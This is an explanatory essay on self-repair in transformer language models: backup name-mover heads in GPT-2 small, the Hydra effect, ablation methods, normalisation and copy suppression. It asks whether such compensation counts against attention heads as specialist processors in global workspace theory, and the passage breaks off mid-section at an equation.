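# Backup attention heads and neural degeneracy: does self-repair count against heads as specialist processors?

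## Attention heads, specialist processors and the question of compensation

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It picks out earlier positions in a text and copies information from them to the current position. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study because it is public and a manageable size, has 144 heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers. A few have jobs that are easy to describe, such as copying a name from the beginning of a sentence to its end. Researchers usually find out what a head does by removing it and seeing what the model then gets wrong. Quite often the model makes fewer errors than expected, because later components change their own output and make up part of the loss. This effect is called self-repair, backup behaviour or the Hydra effect.

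Neuroscientists have long known of a similar effect in the brain, which can keep a function after damage because structurally different parts can do the same job. Biologists call this degeneracy. Global workspace theory, a leading theory of consciousness, presupposes many specialist processors, each with a narrow function, and attention heads are the obvious candidates for that role in a transformer. But can a head be a specialist if other heads do its work once it is removed?

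### From text to prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it predicts the next one. For each position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which at the start holds little more than the identity of the token. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it. The heads bring in information from earlier positions: one part of a head's weights determines which positions it draws on, and another part determines what it writes. The MLP layer, which comes after the heads or works beside them, processes one position at a time. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step from one layer to the next as

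$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

where $z^{l}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the summed output of that layer's heads and $m^{l}$ is the output of its MLP layer. Components only ever add. To cancel an earlier contribution, a later component has to add its negative.

After the last layer, the model normalises the sum, mostly by dividing it by a measure of its size, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix. This produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

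Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied a task that has since become a standard test case in this field. GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such sentences it averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

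### Three ways to remove a head

Ablation means replacing a component's output while the model runs. The weights stay fixed, so the model can't relearn anything, and any compensation happens within a single pass through the layers. The choice of replacement output matters more than it seems.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues distrusted it because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant background. It also gave them noisy results. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of reference texts. The average keeps information common to all those texts, such as the fact that a name comes next, but loses information that varies, such as which name it is. For the reference texts, they used sentences with three unrelated names. The original sentences each repeat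 a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that some name occurs twice, which the task depends on.

The third method, resample ablation, replaces a head's output with the output it produces on another text. Rushing and Nanda (2024) relied mainly on this method in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Its advantage is that later components receive a value the head actually produces. But replacement texts can differ considerably, so the result depends partly on chance. McGrath and colleagues therefore used 15 replacement texts per prompt.

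*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that all three are points on a single scale that nobody had calibrated. The paper uses pairs of statements, one true and one false, and measures how active a component is on each. A dose of +1 leaves the component as it is, 0 sets it halfway between its two values, so that it no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. To apply the paper's arithmetic to invented numbers, suppose a component has the value 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the component to zero on the true statement is then a dose of −3. This goes far past removal, because the component now signals "false" more strongly than it does on the false statement itself. On the false statement, the same zero is a dose of +3 and exaggerates the existing signal. Two experimenters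 who both report ablating a component may therefore have done quite different things to it.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A head can help the model reach the right answer by raising the logit of the right token directly or by supplying something that later components use. The logit of the right token splits almost exactly into one contribution per component, because the final residual stream is a sum and the normalisation is close to a fixed linear step on any given input. Rushing and Nanda call a head's own contribution its direct effect. The total effect is the change in the logit when the experimenter ablates the head and lets everything after it respond.

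The Mary-and-John task has examples of both. Wang and colleagues found "name-mover" heads in the late layers that have a large direct effect because they copy "Mary" into the final sum. In somewhat earlier layers, they found heads whose output keeps the name movers from attending to "John". These earlier heads affect the answer through the name movers, so ablation would detect their contribution but measuring direct effects would not.

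One would therefore expect the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect. The head's own contribution goes, and whatever relied on the head may break as well. McGrath and colleagues, who worked with a language model of 7 billion parameters at Google DeepMind, expected exactly this and found the reverse for most prompts and layers. Later attention layers were contributing more than before, and they named this the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. (They concede that the myth fits loosely, since sometimes only one head gains in importance.)

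Rushing and Nanda turn the gap between the two effects into a measure:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

The first term is the change in the correct token's logit, and the second is the change in the head's direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and resample ablation reduces this to about zero, a change of −0.5. If nothing else in the model responded, the logit would also fall by 0.5, but it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has made up three fifths of the loss.

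| Head's direct effect | Change in logit after ablation | Self-repair | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Nothing made up for the loss |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the model does better without the head |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | Breakage: later components also do worse |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | Partial repair for a head that worked against the answer |

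The last two rows both have a negative sign but mean opposite things, so Rushing and Nanda read the figure together with the sign of the head's original effect.

A self-repair score is a net figure for the rest of the network. A value of 0.3 may come from one later head that now copies the name, from forty components that each shifted a little, or from a gain of 0.5 in one place and a loss of 0.2 in another. Even the final normalisation can contribute, although it has no specialised function. If the ablation shrinks the sum of the components' outputs, the model divides by a smaller number, which increases the effect of every remaining contribution. A positive score is therefore a reason to look for a backup head, but it is far from enough to establish that one exists.

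### Specialists and a shared workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory in 1988. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the brain as containing a collection of specialised, largely independent processors, for vision, language, motor control and so on, which work fast, in parallel and outside awareness. A workspace of very limited capacity connects them. At any moment one piece of information enters the workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors so that any of them can act on it. On this theory, being conscious of something means that the information has entered the workspace. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) calls the entry of information "uptake" and its distribution "broadcast", and attributes the need for selective attention to the bottleneck between them. According to the theory, the bottleneck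 is also why people absorbed in one task can miss a person in a gorilla suit.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) describes a small language model with specialist modules deliberately built in. One module reads only records of who holds which object, and another reads only records of where each person is. The model needs both kinds of record to answer "Where is the football?", and the modules can exchange information only through a workspace. Neither module can read the other's records, so there is no doubt about which information each one has on its own.

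Dehaene and Naccache point out that an ordinary transformer has no built-in separation between modules and workspace, although they think that training produces one. All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, and every later layer can read what they write. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens this to a broadcast, but notes that it lasts only for one forward pass. The fullest evidence for a workspace in a language model comes from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found a small set of internal representations in Anthropic's Claude models that the model can report, hold in mind and reason with. They say they have no evidence that the rest of the processing consists of encapsulated modules with specific functions. Their findings therefore give some support to the theory's account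 of a workspace, but leave open whether these models also contain the specialist processors it describes.

Attention heads are natural candidates for specialist processors. Each has its own weights, experimenters can remove them one at a time, and some have narrow functions that have held up under close study. But not every head is a candidate. Gurnee and colleagues also identified a small group of heads that relay workspace contents from one position to another. When they ablated this group, the rate at which the model reported a concept they had planted fell from 0.54 to 0.09. These heads seem to be part of the workspace itself rather than specialist processors that use it.

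Whether self-repair counts against heads as specialist processors also matters for assessing consciousness in AI. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (Butlin et al., 2025) proposes assessing AI systems by indicators drawn from neuroscientific theories, including global workspace theory. If a transformer has no specialist processors, it lacks something that theory starts from, however good its workspace may be.

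### Redundancy and degeneracy

Engineers protect a function by duplicating the part that performs it. This is redundancy, in which identical parts do the same job. In degeneracy, structurally different parts can do the same job. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* (Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues, 2010) contrasts a boat that has two identical engines with one that has sails and oars. Either boat can lose one means of propulsion and keep moving, but sails and oars have nothing in common except that they move the boat.

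Redundant and degenerate parts differ in how they respond when conditions change. Bad fuel stops both of a boat's engines at once, but a boat with sails and oars can be rowed in a calm and sailed when the crew is too tired to row. In *Networked buffering*, Whitacre and Bender (2010) distinguish the two partly on this basis. Purely redundant parts respond alike under all conditions, while degenerate parts do so only under some. Degenerate parts may also have separate uses, such as when an oar is used to push a boat off a sandbank.

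Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, calls the genetic code the classical example of degeneracy from biology. DNA has four bases, and three in a row specify one amino acid, a building block of proteins. There are therefore 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible triplets for only twenty amino acids, as *Design Principles for Neurorobotics* calculates, so several triplets often specify the same amino acid. GAA and GAG, for instance, both specify glutamic acid, and a mutation that turns the first into the second leaves the protein unchanged. The example clearly illustrates how different structures can produce the same output. It is less helpful for showing how those structures can do different jobs under different conditions, which may be the more important part of the idea for attention heads.

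### What a takeover would mean

Suppose a researcher removes a head that copies names, and the model goes on copying names because other heads take over. Wang and colleagues were the first to report such backup heads. A sceptic will conclude that the removed head was never a specialist. On this view, the job belonged to the network or to a loose group of heads, and the removed head merely happened to do most of it. The better a model compensates, the less sense it would then make to assign functions to its parts.

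Self-repair can also be evidence that heads are specialists. When a surgeon takes a kidney from a living donor, the remaining kidney grows and filters more blood, but nobody infers that kidneys are general-purpose organs. Similarly, if a specific job passes from a few heads to a few others, the model seems to be full of specialists, with some in reserve. The comparison helps only as far as the backup heads resemble the remaining kidney. If the job spread across many different heads, as if the donor's liver, spleen and several other organs had each taken on a little filtering, we would begin to wonder how specialised the heads were.

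Some of the dispute comes from expecting ablation to show more than it can. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, observe that removing heads one at a time can understate the importance of both the primary head, because others cover its loss, and the backup head, because it has not yet done anything in the intact model. He and Wu give a clear example of the first error. They trained a version of their network with a second route between its modules. Zeroing the workspace then did so little damage that the workspace looked nearly unnecessary. Yet when they replaced a message in it with one from a different input, the answer changed accordingly, so the network was using a channel that it could do without. Bernard gives a similar warning for neuroscience, where a drug that blocks one type of ion channel may disturb the rhythm of one animal's neurons and do nothing in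 another animal whose neurons reach the same rhythm by other means. In both fields, the sceptic can't conclude that a component isn't doing the job just because it is replaceable.

Compensation may also occur without any takeover. Ahmad and colleagues contend that the components that seem to step in were already counteracting the removed one, and that its removal merely leaves their effect unopposed. In that case there are no reserves, and compensation is evidence for neither a committee nor spare specialists. Even if some heads do take over, the sceptic still needs the premise that a specialist must be irreplaceable, whereas Dehaene and Naccache ask for processors that are specialised and largely independent.

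## Removing heads and layers: what takes over, and how much

Wang and colleagues first found backup heads while testing their account of how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary" in the Mary-and-John sentences. To check that they had found every head that copies names, they removed the ones they knew about. To their surprise, the model could still do the task.

### How GPT-2 small finds the right name

Their account involves 26 of the model's 144 heads. They built the test sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, and the right answer was always the name that occurred only once. The heads work in stages, much as a person might solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the one that is left.

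At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads provide the same information but need the output of an earlier head. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A now occurs again, the head attends to B. It finds B using a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which has recorded at B's position that A came just before. In the Mary-and-John task, induction heads indicate only that "John" has occurred before, and where.

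Four inhibition heads then carry the information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John". They mainly pass on the position of the first "John", and only secondarily the name itself. The three name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it into the final sum. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head raised most, compared with less than 20% for an average head, which makes the name movers strong candidates for specialists.

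Two other heads also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, which counteracts the name movers. This is a case of copy suppression.

### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they measured every head's direct effect again, heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They called eight of these "backup name movers".

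Wang and colleagues arrived at eight heads by taking those whose effect exceeded a 2% threshold and leaving out any that already belonged to another group, although some inhibition heads were also raising the right name's score by then. They call the choice arbitrary and add that the exact selection makes little difference to how their circuit behaves. Only half of the eight closely resemble name movers in the intact model.

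The eight backup heads account for only part of the compensation. After the ablation, the two heads that lower the logit of "Mary" lowered it less, and one of them began to raise it. The 5% therefore reflects both the heads that added more and the heads that subtracted less. Anyone who cites it as a measure of how well the backups replaced the name movers is also crediting the backups with the change in those two heads.

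Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and found a somewhat larger loss. On their prompts the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29 (11%), while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The more name movers they removed, the more the backups contributed, whereas the contribution of a matched set of random heads hardly changed. When they removed the name movers and held the backups at their normal output, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups' response helps to keep the right name ahead. But the backups' contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice that further drop, so presumably other components changed in turn.

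Wang and colleagues had already seen signs that their list was incomplete. They compared their circuit, running alone, with the whole model after removing the same heads from both. The two behaved alike when they chose the heads at random or removed a whole group, but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit already included the eight backups, so the model probably has other ways of compensating for lost heads that nobody had yet described.

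These findings cover one small model and one kind of sentence. They leave out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues did not try to explain.

### Dropout as an explanation

Wang and colleagues suspected that models develop backup heads because of dropout, a common training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero at each step. A model that depends on a few components will make bad predictions whenever dropout disrupts them, so training should favour models that can manage without any particular component.

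The Hydra effect study by McGrath and colleagues used a model trained without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers, so this explanation cannot apply to it. The model belongs to the Chinchilla family and has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. The prompts were 1,209 unfinished statements of fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". The researchers ablated one whole layer at a time, either all the heads in an attention layer or an MLP layer, and recorded how each later layer's direct effect on the model's favoured token changed.

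In one of their examples, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several MLP layers had been lowering the logit of the favoured token, an effect the researchers call erasure, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

A model trained without dropout can still repair itself, so dropout can't be the general cause of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues say they disprove the earlier hypothesis, which is fair as a claim about the general cause. But dropout may still strengthen the effect in models that use it, such as GPT-2. Testing this would require training two models that differ only in dropout, which neither study did.

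The idea has survived in a weaker form. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on Mary-and-John sentences increased the self-repair of one of the three name movers. It tentatively suggests that dropout and a strengthened circuit had produced more backup heads. That may be right, but further training also changes much else in the model that could explain the increase.

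*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more awkward finding for the dropout hypothesis. In intact models from five of seven families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer just before it wrote. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, and the researchers cautiously suggest that dropout may be the reason. If they are right, dropout prevents one form of internal correction. Since GPT-2 lacks this form, it can't be what preserved GPT-2's performance on the Mary-and-John task.

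McGrath and colleagues find the Hydra effect puzzling because it protects the model against damage that never occurs in use, and so seems to waste parameters. They conjecture that components may sometimes break during training, and that this "natural dropout" would favour models that can tolerate such failures, even without artificial dropout. They did not test the idea, and could not have done so with their data, because they studied only a finished model. A test would have to find components that break during training and check whether backups form afterwards.

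### What 70% and 92% mean

McGrath and colleagues went on to ablate every layer on every prompt. For each ablation they added up the changes in later layers:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later layers}} \left( \text{DE}_{\text{after}} - \text{DE}_{\text{before}} \right)$$

where DE is a layer's direct effect on the logit of the favoured token. They then plotted compensation against the direct effect of the ablated layer, with one point per prompt, and fitted a straight line. The slope of this line is the fraction of the loss that later layers restore. In the middle layers it was about 0.7, so for every logit the ablation took away, the rest of the network gave back roughly 0.7. In all layers past the thirteenth it was less than 1, which means that repair was incomplete.

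The relation does not hold at either end of the network. Early layers have almost no direct effect to restore, and ablating them does harm by removing input that later layers need. The last few layers have hardly anything after them that could compensate.

In the study, compensation at layer 23 explains 92% of the variance in the changes between the intact and the ablated network. Variance explained measures how closely the points lie to the fitted line, whatever its slope, so this figure does not mean that 92% of the damage was repaired. If later layers gave back exactly one tenth of every loss, all the points would lie on the line and the variance explained would be 100%, although nine tenths of the damage would remain. The 92% shows that the response at layer 23 is regular, but its size has to be read from the slope.

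The layer 23 result is also poor evidence for backup heads, because hardly any of the response came from heads. McGrath and colleagues measured attention and MLP layers separately and found that attention plays the larger part after ablations early in the network, but that the balance shifts towards MLP layers with depth. By layer 22 the MLP response was a much better predictor than the attention response, and at layer 23 nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers erasing less, which can happen without any head taking over. The 70% figure has a milder version of this problem, because it adds the increase from attention layers to the decrease in erasure.

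The study establishes that, in a much larger model than GPT-2 small and on a different task, some later attention layers contribute more after an earlier one is removed. It can't show whether a single head in such a layer does the extra work or many heads share it. McGrath and colleagues also leave open whether the same heads compensate on different prompts, which matters a good deal here because a reserve specialist should compensate whenever its function is needed.

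### Single heads on ordinary text

Both studies chose their prompts to bring out one ability, and both removed several heads at once. Rushing and Nanda instead ran Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model from a family built for research, on a million tokens of the general text it had seen in training. They ablated each head separately and compared its average direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the average change in that logit. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the head's direct effect. They found the same in other sizes of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, mostly in the later layers.

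Self-repair is common and is not limited to tasks that researchers have picked out, but it is partial. Removing a head still causes a small but noticeable loss on average, and some of the apparent repair is an effect of the final normalisation. Even heads in Pythia-1B's last layer seem to undergo repair, although no head or MLP layer comes after them.

Averages hide how much self-repair varies between individual predictions. Rushing and Nanda plotted single tokens for selected heads in Pythia-410M and found that the same head might undergo almost no repair on one token and so much on another that the model did better without the head. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, they found no clear relation between that effect and how much the model lost when the head was removed. They say the data contradict rules such as "late heads are 70% repaired", and they doubt that a single mechanism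 explains all self-repair.

The noise also makes it hard to say how much repair there is. Self-repair can be expressed as a percentage of the head's direct effect, but a typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a small share of tokens, and dividing by numbers close to zero gives absurd results. Rushing and Nanda concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect, and for some calculations they also cut off percentages below 0 and above 100. These choices are sensible, but they affect the result enough to make percentages from different studies hard to compare.

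If dropout is not the cause, the iterative inference hypothesis may explain why repair is so widespread, as Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional guess at the next token, and each layer reduces the remaining error. For example, several heads may be able to copy a name. The first to detect the signal that a name is needed copies it and probably marks the task as done. If that head is removed, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. Repair would then be a by-product of how the model normally works, and the model would not need to be trained for it. In support, Rushing and Nanda found heads that respond to their own output. When they added the output of one head in GPT-2 medium back into its input, the head contributed less, as if the task were already done.

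They acknowledge that the Mary-and-John circuit does not fit well with a picture of layers that each improve the same guess, because its inhibition heads have to act before its name movers do.

### Heads without a backup?

Rushing and Nanda report that models do not seem to compensate for the removal of induction heads and previous-token heads. They suggest that these heads may do work so basic that the model always relies on them, but they call the observation anecdotal and give no figures. If the observation held up, even a sceptic who thinks a specialist must be irreplaceable would have to accept these heads as specialists.

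Previous-token heads help mainly by supplying information to induction heads, and they may have little direct effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda measured only the repair of direct effects. If a previous-token head were removed and another head began to supply the missing information, their method might well not detect it.

Later work suggests the opposite for induction heads, at least in some models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests models on a block of random tokens repeated once. A model with working induction heads predicts the second block far better than the first. Ablating the five strongest induction heads removed only 4.7% of this gain in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large, which the paper describes as extreme cases of compensation. In four other models, the five strongest heads did matter on their own.

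"Compensation" may be the wrong word. GPT-2 large might have many induction heads working all the time, so that removing five makes little difference and nothing else has to change. That would be closer to redundancy than to a takeover. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the model has no substitute for its induction heads.

### Newer and larger models

The most thorough replication so far is *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, by Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026). They used the Mary-and-John task to look for heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 8B and two families of models, Pythia and Meta's OPT, and found self-repair in all of them. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest of these heads triggered 0.97 logits of self-repair. When they removed many more, the model still favoured the right name on average, even though the removed heads had supplied more than the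 entire logit difference.

The Pythia models are the most informative because they were trained on the same text in the same order and differ mainly in size. Gupta and colleagues removed enough heads from each model to take away a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits, and tested the result on 2,000 new sentences. They also identified the heads that responded most, the smallest set that accounted for 90% of the increase, and repeated the ablation with these heads held at their normal output. The table gives their figures in logits, and the percentages are calculated from the first two columns.

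| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share made up | Heads that responded most | Further fall with these heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 9 | 0.15 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 14 | 0.38 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 19 | 0.84 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 32 | 0.11 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 34 | 0.30 |

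The three smaller models did slightly better without the heads than with them, so their falls are negative. The three larger models made up less than half of the loss, but backup heads still helped in them, since holding those heads fixed made performance worse at every size.

The column of responding heads bears on whether a model keeps specialists in reserve. In the 1B model, one head accounts for nearly all of the increase, as we would expect from a reserve specialist. In the 12B model, the increase is spread over 34 heads, which looks more like a function that many heads share. But larger models also have more heads in total, so the spread may be less remarkable than it seems.

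Even the 1B model, with only one responding head, evidently had more than one way of keeping "Mary" ahead. When the researchers held that head fixed, the logit difference was still 0.13 above normal. The full loss of about 0.8 appeared only when they also held the copy-suppressing heads fixed.

The trend with size may partly reflect the method, because Gupta and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero, and zero may lie further from a head's usual output in some models than in others. There is also only one trained model of each size, so their error bars measure variation between sentences, not how much a second 12B model might differ from the first. But a gentler kind of damage gave a similar result. When they stored the heads' weights at very low precision instead of removing the heads, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the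 largest, and from 41% to 98% in OPT.

Other recent reports of self-repair in newer models mainly concern units other than whole heads. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) finds it in small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models among attention scores, the numbers that determine how a head divides its attention between positions. A head's attention always adds up to the same total, so if one position loses its share, the others gain. That can keep the output steady without one head replacing another. Ahmad and colleagues found compensation in four instruction-tuned models, mostly in units smaller than heads.

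### What a steady output leaves open

If a model's output barely changes after researchers remove a head or layer, the model can do without that part, but the result doesn't show why. A 5% fall in the logit difference is equally consistent with specialized backup heads taking over and with many less specialized heads sharing the work. Recording which other heads change narrows the possibilities, but a head may change because it has taken on a new job or because its input has changed.

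A steady output also can't show that the substitute does the same thing in the same way. McGrath and colleagues point out that a later layer might restore only the logit, or might also restore information that the lost layer supplied to the rest of the network, and their measurements don't distinguish the two. The problem is worse with a single test task, because different methods can give the same answers. For example, a head that copied whichever name was not the subject of the last clause and a head that copied whichever name occurred only once would both produce "Mary" every time.

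Testing the model on other sentences could show whether the backup heads find the name in the same way as the name movers. Wang and colleagues found that inserting "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, so that both names occur twice, makes the intact GPT-2 small rate the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. If the backup heads rely on the same signals as the name movers, a model without its name movers should fail on the same sentences about as often. Failures on different sentences would mean that the backups identify "Mary" in another way.

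## Separating real takeover from side effects

A model that loses a head can still keep its answer in three ways, all of which appear in this invented example. Suppose "Mary" leads "John" by 3 logits. A name mover contributes 2 of these, other components contribute 1.8, and a suppressing head takes off 0.8. Without the name mover, the lead should fall to 1. But the suppressing head now has less to suppress and takes off only 0.3, so the lead is 1.5. Another head, which used to add nothing, starts copying the name and adds 0.6, raising the lead to 2.1. Finally, the residual stream has shrunk, so the model divides it by a number 5% smaller than before, and the lead comes out at about 2.2, a loss of 0.8 logits instead of 2.

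Only the head that starts copying resembles a substitute taking over. The suppressing head does what it always does, and the division is arithmetic.

### What normalisation adds

Rushing and Nanda expected heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all self-repair, and were surprised to find that the final normalisation contributes too. They work out its effect for a head in the last layer of a Pythia model. In these models the MLP layer works beside the heads, so no component comes after such a head and only the normalisation can respond to its removal:

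$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Here $S$ is the number the model divides by before the ablation and $S'$ is the number afterwards. If they are equal, the first term is zero and the logit changes by exactly the change in the head's direct effect. If $S'$ is smaller, the first term adds a fraction of the token's entire logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution. When $S/S'$ is only 1.02, the first term widens a 10-logit lead of one token over another by 0.2. The second term multiplies the loss by the same ratio, but the loss is smaller than the logit.

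The divisor shrinks because components tend to write in similar directions, especially when several of them promote the same token. A head whose output points the same way as the rest makes the sum longer, and a replacement output from an unrelated text probably won't. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating a last-layer head in the same model could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been increasing it.

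Rescaling multiplies all the scores by nearly the same factor, so it can widen a lead but can't reverse one. A factor of 1.02 would add about 0.07 to GPT-2 small's usual lead of 3.56 for the right name, far too little to make up for the loss of three name movers. Gong and colleagues also found that the backup heads kept about 81% of their increase when the normalisation was frozen.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation contributes around 30%, which they calculated as a share of the head's direct effect but in some places describe as a share of self-repair. Because they cut off extreme percentages before averaging, the figure might mean that normalisation makes up for 30% of the loss on a typical token, or that it makes up for more than the whole loss on 30% of tokens and does little on the others. They recommend treating the figure as a sign that the effect exists rather than as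 a precise measurement.

Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation in the neurons they checked. The two results are compatible because Ahmad and colleagues replaced a component's value with the one it has on the opposite statement, or an exaggerated version of that value, instead of deleting it. This replacement need not shrink the residual stream. How much normalisation matters therefore depends partly on how the experimenter removes the head, and zero ablation is the method most likely to inflate its importance.

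### Heads and neurons that suppress the answer

The two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of "Mary" seem to harm the model's predictions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, explain what the stronger head does in ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again, because words that have appeared once often reappear. The suppressing head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In the Mary-and-John task, the same process lowers the score of "Mary", even though it is the correct answer.

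They could read much of this from the weights. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's score is among the ten it lowers most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 77% of its effect on the model's predictions across a large sample of web text. Few heads have such a well-documented job, so this one is a good candidate for a specialist, even though its response to an ablation is a side effect.

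The repair follows from the mechanism. If no component predicts "Mary", there is nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and calculated each later component's share of the repair:

$$\text{share of component } c = \frac{\text{DE}_{c,\text{after}} - \text{DE}_{c,\text{before}}}{\sum_{i}\left(\text{DE}_{i,\text{after}} - \text{DE}_{i,\text{before}}\right)}$$

The two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the summed direct effects on the logit difference across all the components after the name movers. That is a large share for heads that copy nothing, but the figure applies to one task in one small model and leaves out normalisation.

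MLP layers contain neurons that do something similar. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, a component adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the component also removes the reason for the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, where each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the neuron that responded most made up for 10% of an ablated head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens tested. In Pythia-160M, the neuron that contributed most to repair typically lowered the correct token's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterward.

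The neurons responsible vary from prompt to prompt. For the Pythia-160M head that Rushing and Nanda studied, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. They give no overall share for such neurons because slight changes to the experiment could easily have altered it. Many other neurons also shift slightly in opposite directions and largely cancel out, so a few strong neurons can add up to more than the layer's whole contribution.

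### Do backup heads switch on?

McDougall and colleagues also compared suppressing heads with backup heads. In the intact model, the name movers' output makes the suppressing heads attend more to "Mary" and the backup heads attend less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the suppressing heads suppress less and the backup heads copy more. Both groups respond to the same missing signal, but only the backup heads do more of the name movers' work.

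Ahmad and colleagues contend that this distinction is mistaken and that nothing takes over. They changed the output of two name movers in steps, from its normal value to its value when the two names are swapped. In seven of the ten later heads in the circuit that could respond, the contribution to the correct name rose almost linearly as the name movers' signal weakened. The contribution of a backup that switches on only when needed should stay flat until the signal falls below some level, then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found no such threshold, and they call all seven heads "counterweights" that were already opposing the name movers.

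The straight lines are good evidence against a switch, but they don't rule out takeover, because a head that contributes more as another contributes less is still taking over work, even if the change is gradual. Ahmad and colleagues define a counterweight by its slope alone, so any head whose contribution rises as the signal falls qualifies, whether it used to subtract a lot or add a little. One of the seven counterweights is the remaining name mover, which copies "Mary" in the intact model. Five are backup heads, and McDougall and colleagues measured no large negative effect from the backup heads before the ablation but a clear positive one after it.

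Their description fits better for the true-or-false task, where they studied mostly single neurons. They highlight one neuron in each of four models. According to the fitted lines, each of these neurons still opposed the right answer when the main component carried no signal, though less than before, and supported it only when the main component signalled the wrong one. These neurons opposed whatever the main component signalled rather than standing in for it.

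Compensation might also be an erratic reaction to a state that never occurs in normal use, a possibility Rushing and Nanda take seriously. A good control is to disturb the model by the same amount, but in a way unrelated to what the removed component computed. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) does this for a vision model that is only partly a transformer, and finds that compensation depended on what the removed block computed, not on the size of the disturbance. If this also holds in language models, self-repair is at least a response to the loss of something specific, though that response could still be weaker suppression.

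### Adding up the parts

Gupta and colleagues, whose Pythia experiments showed less repair in larger models, separate the possible causes with an equation:

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

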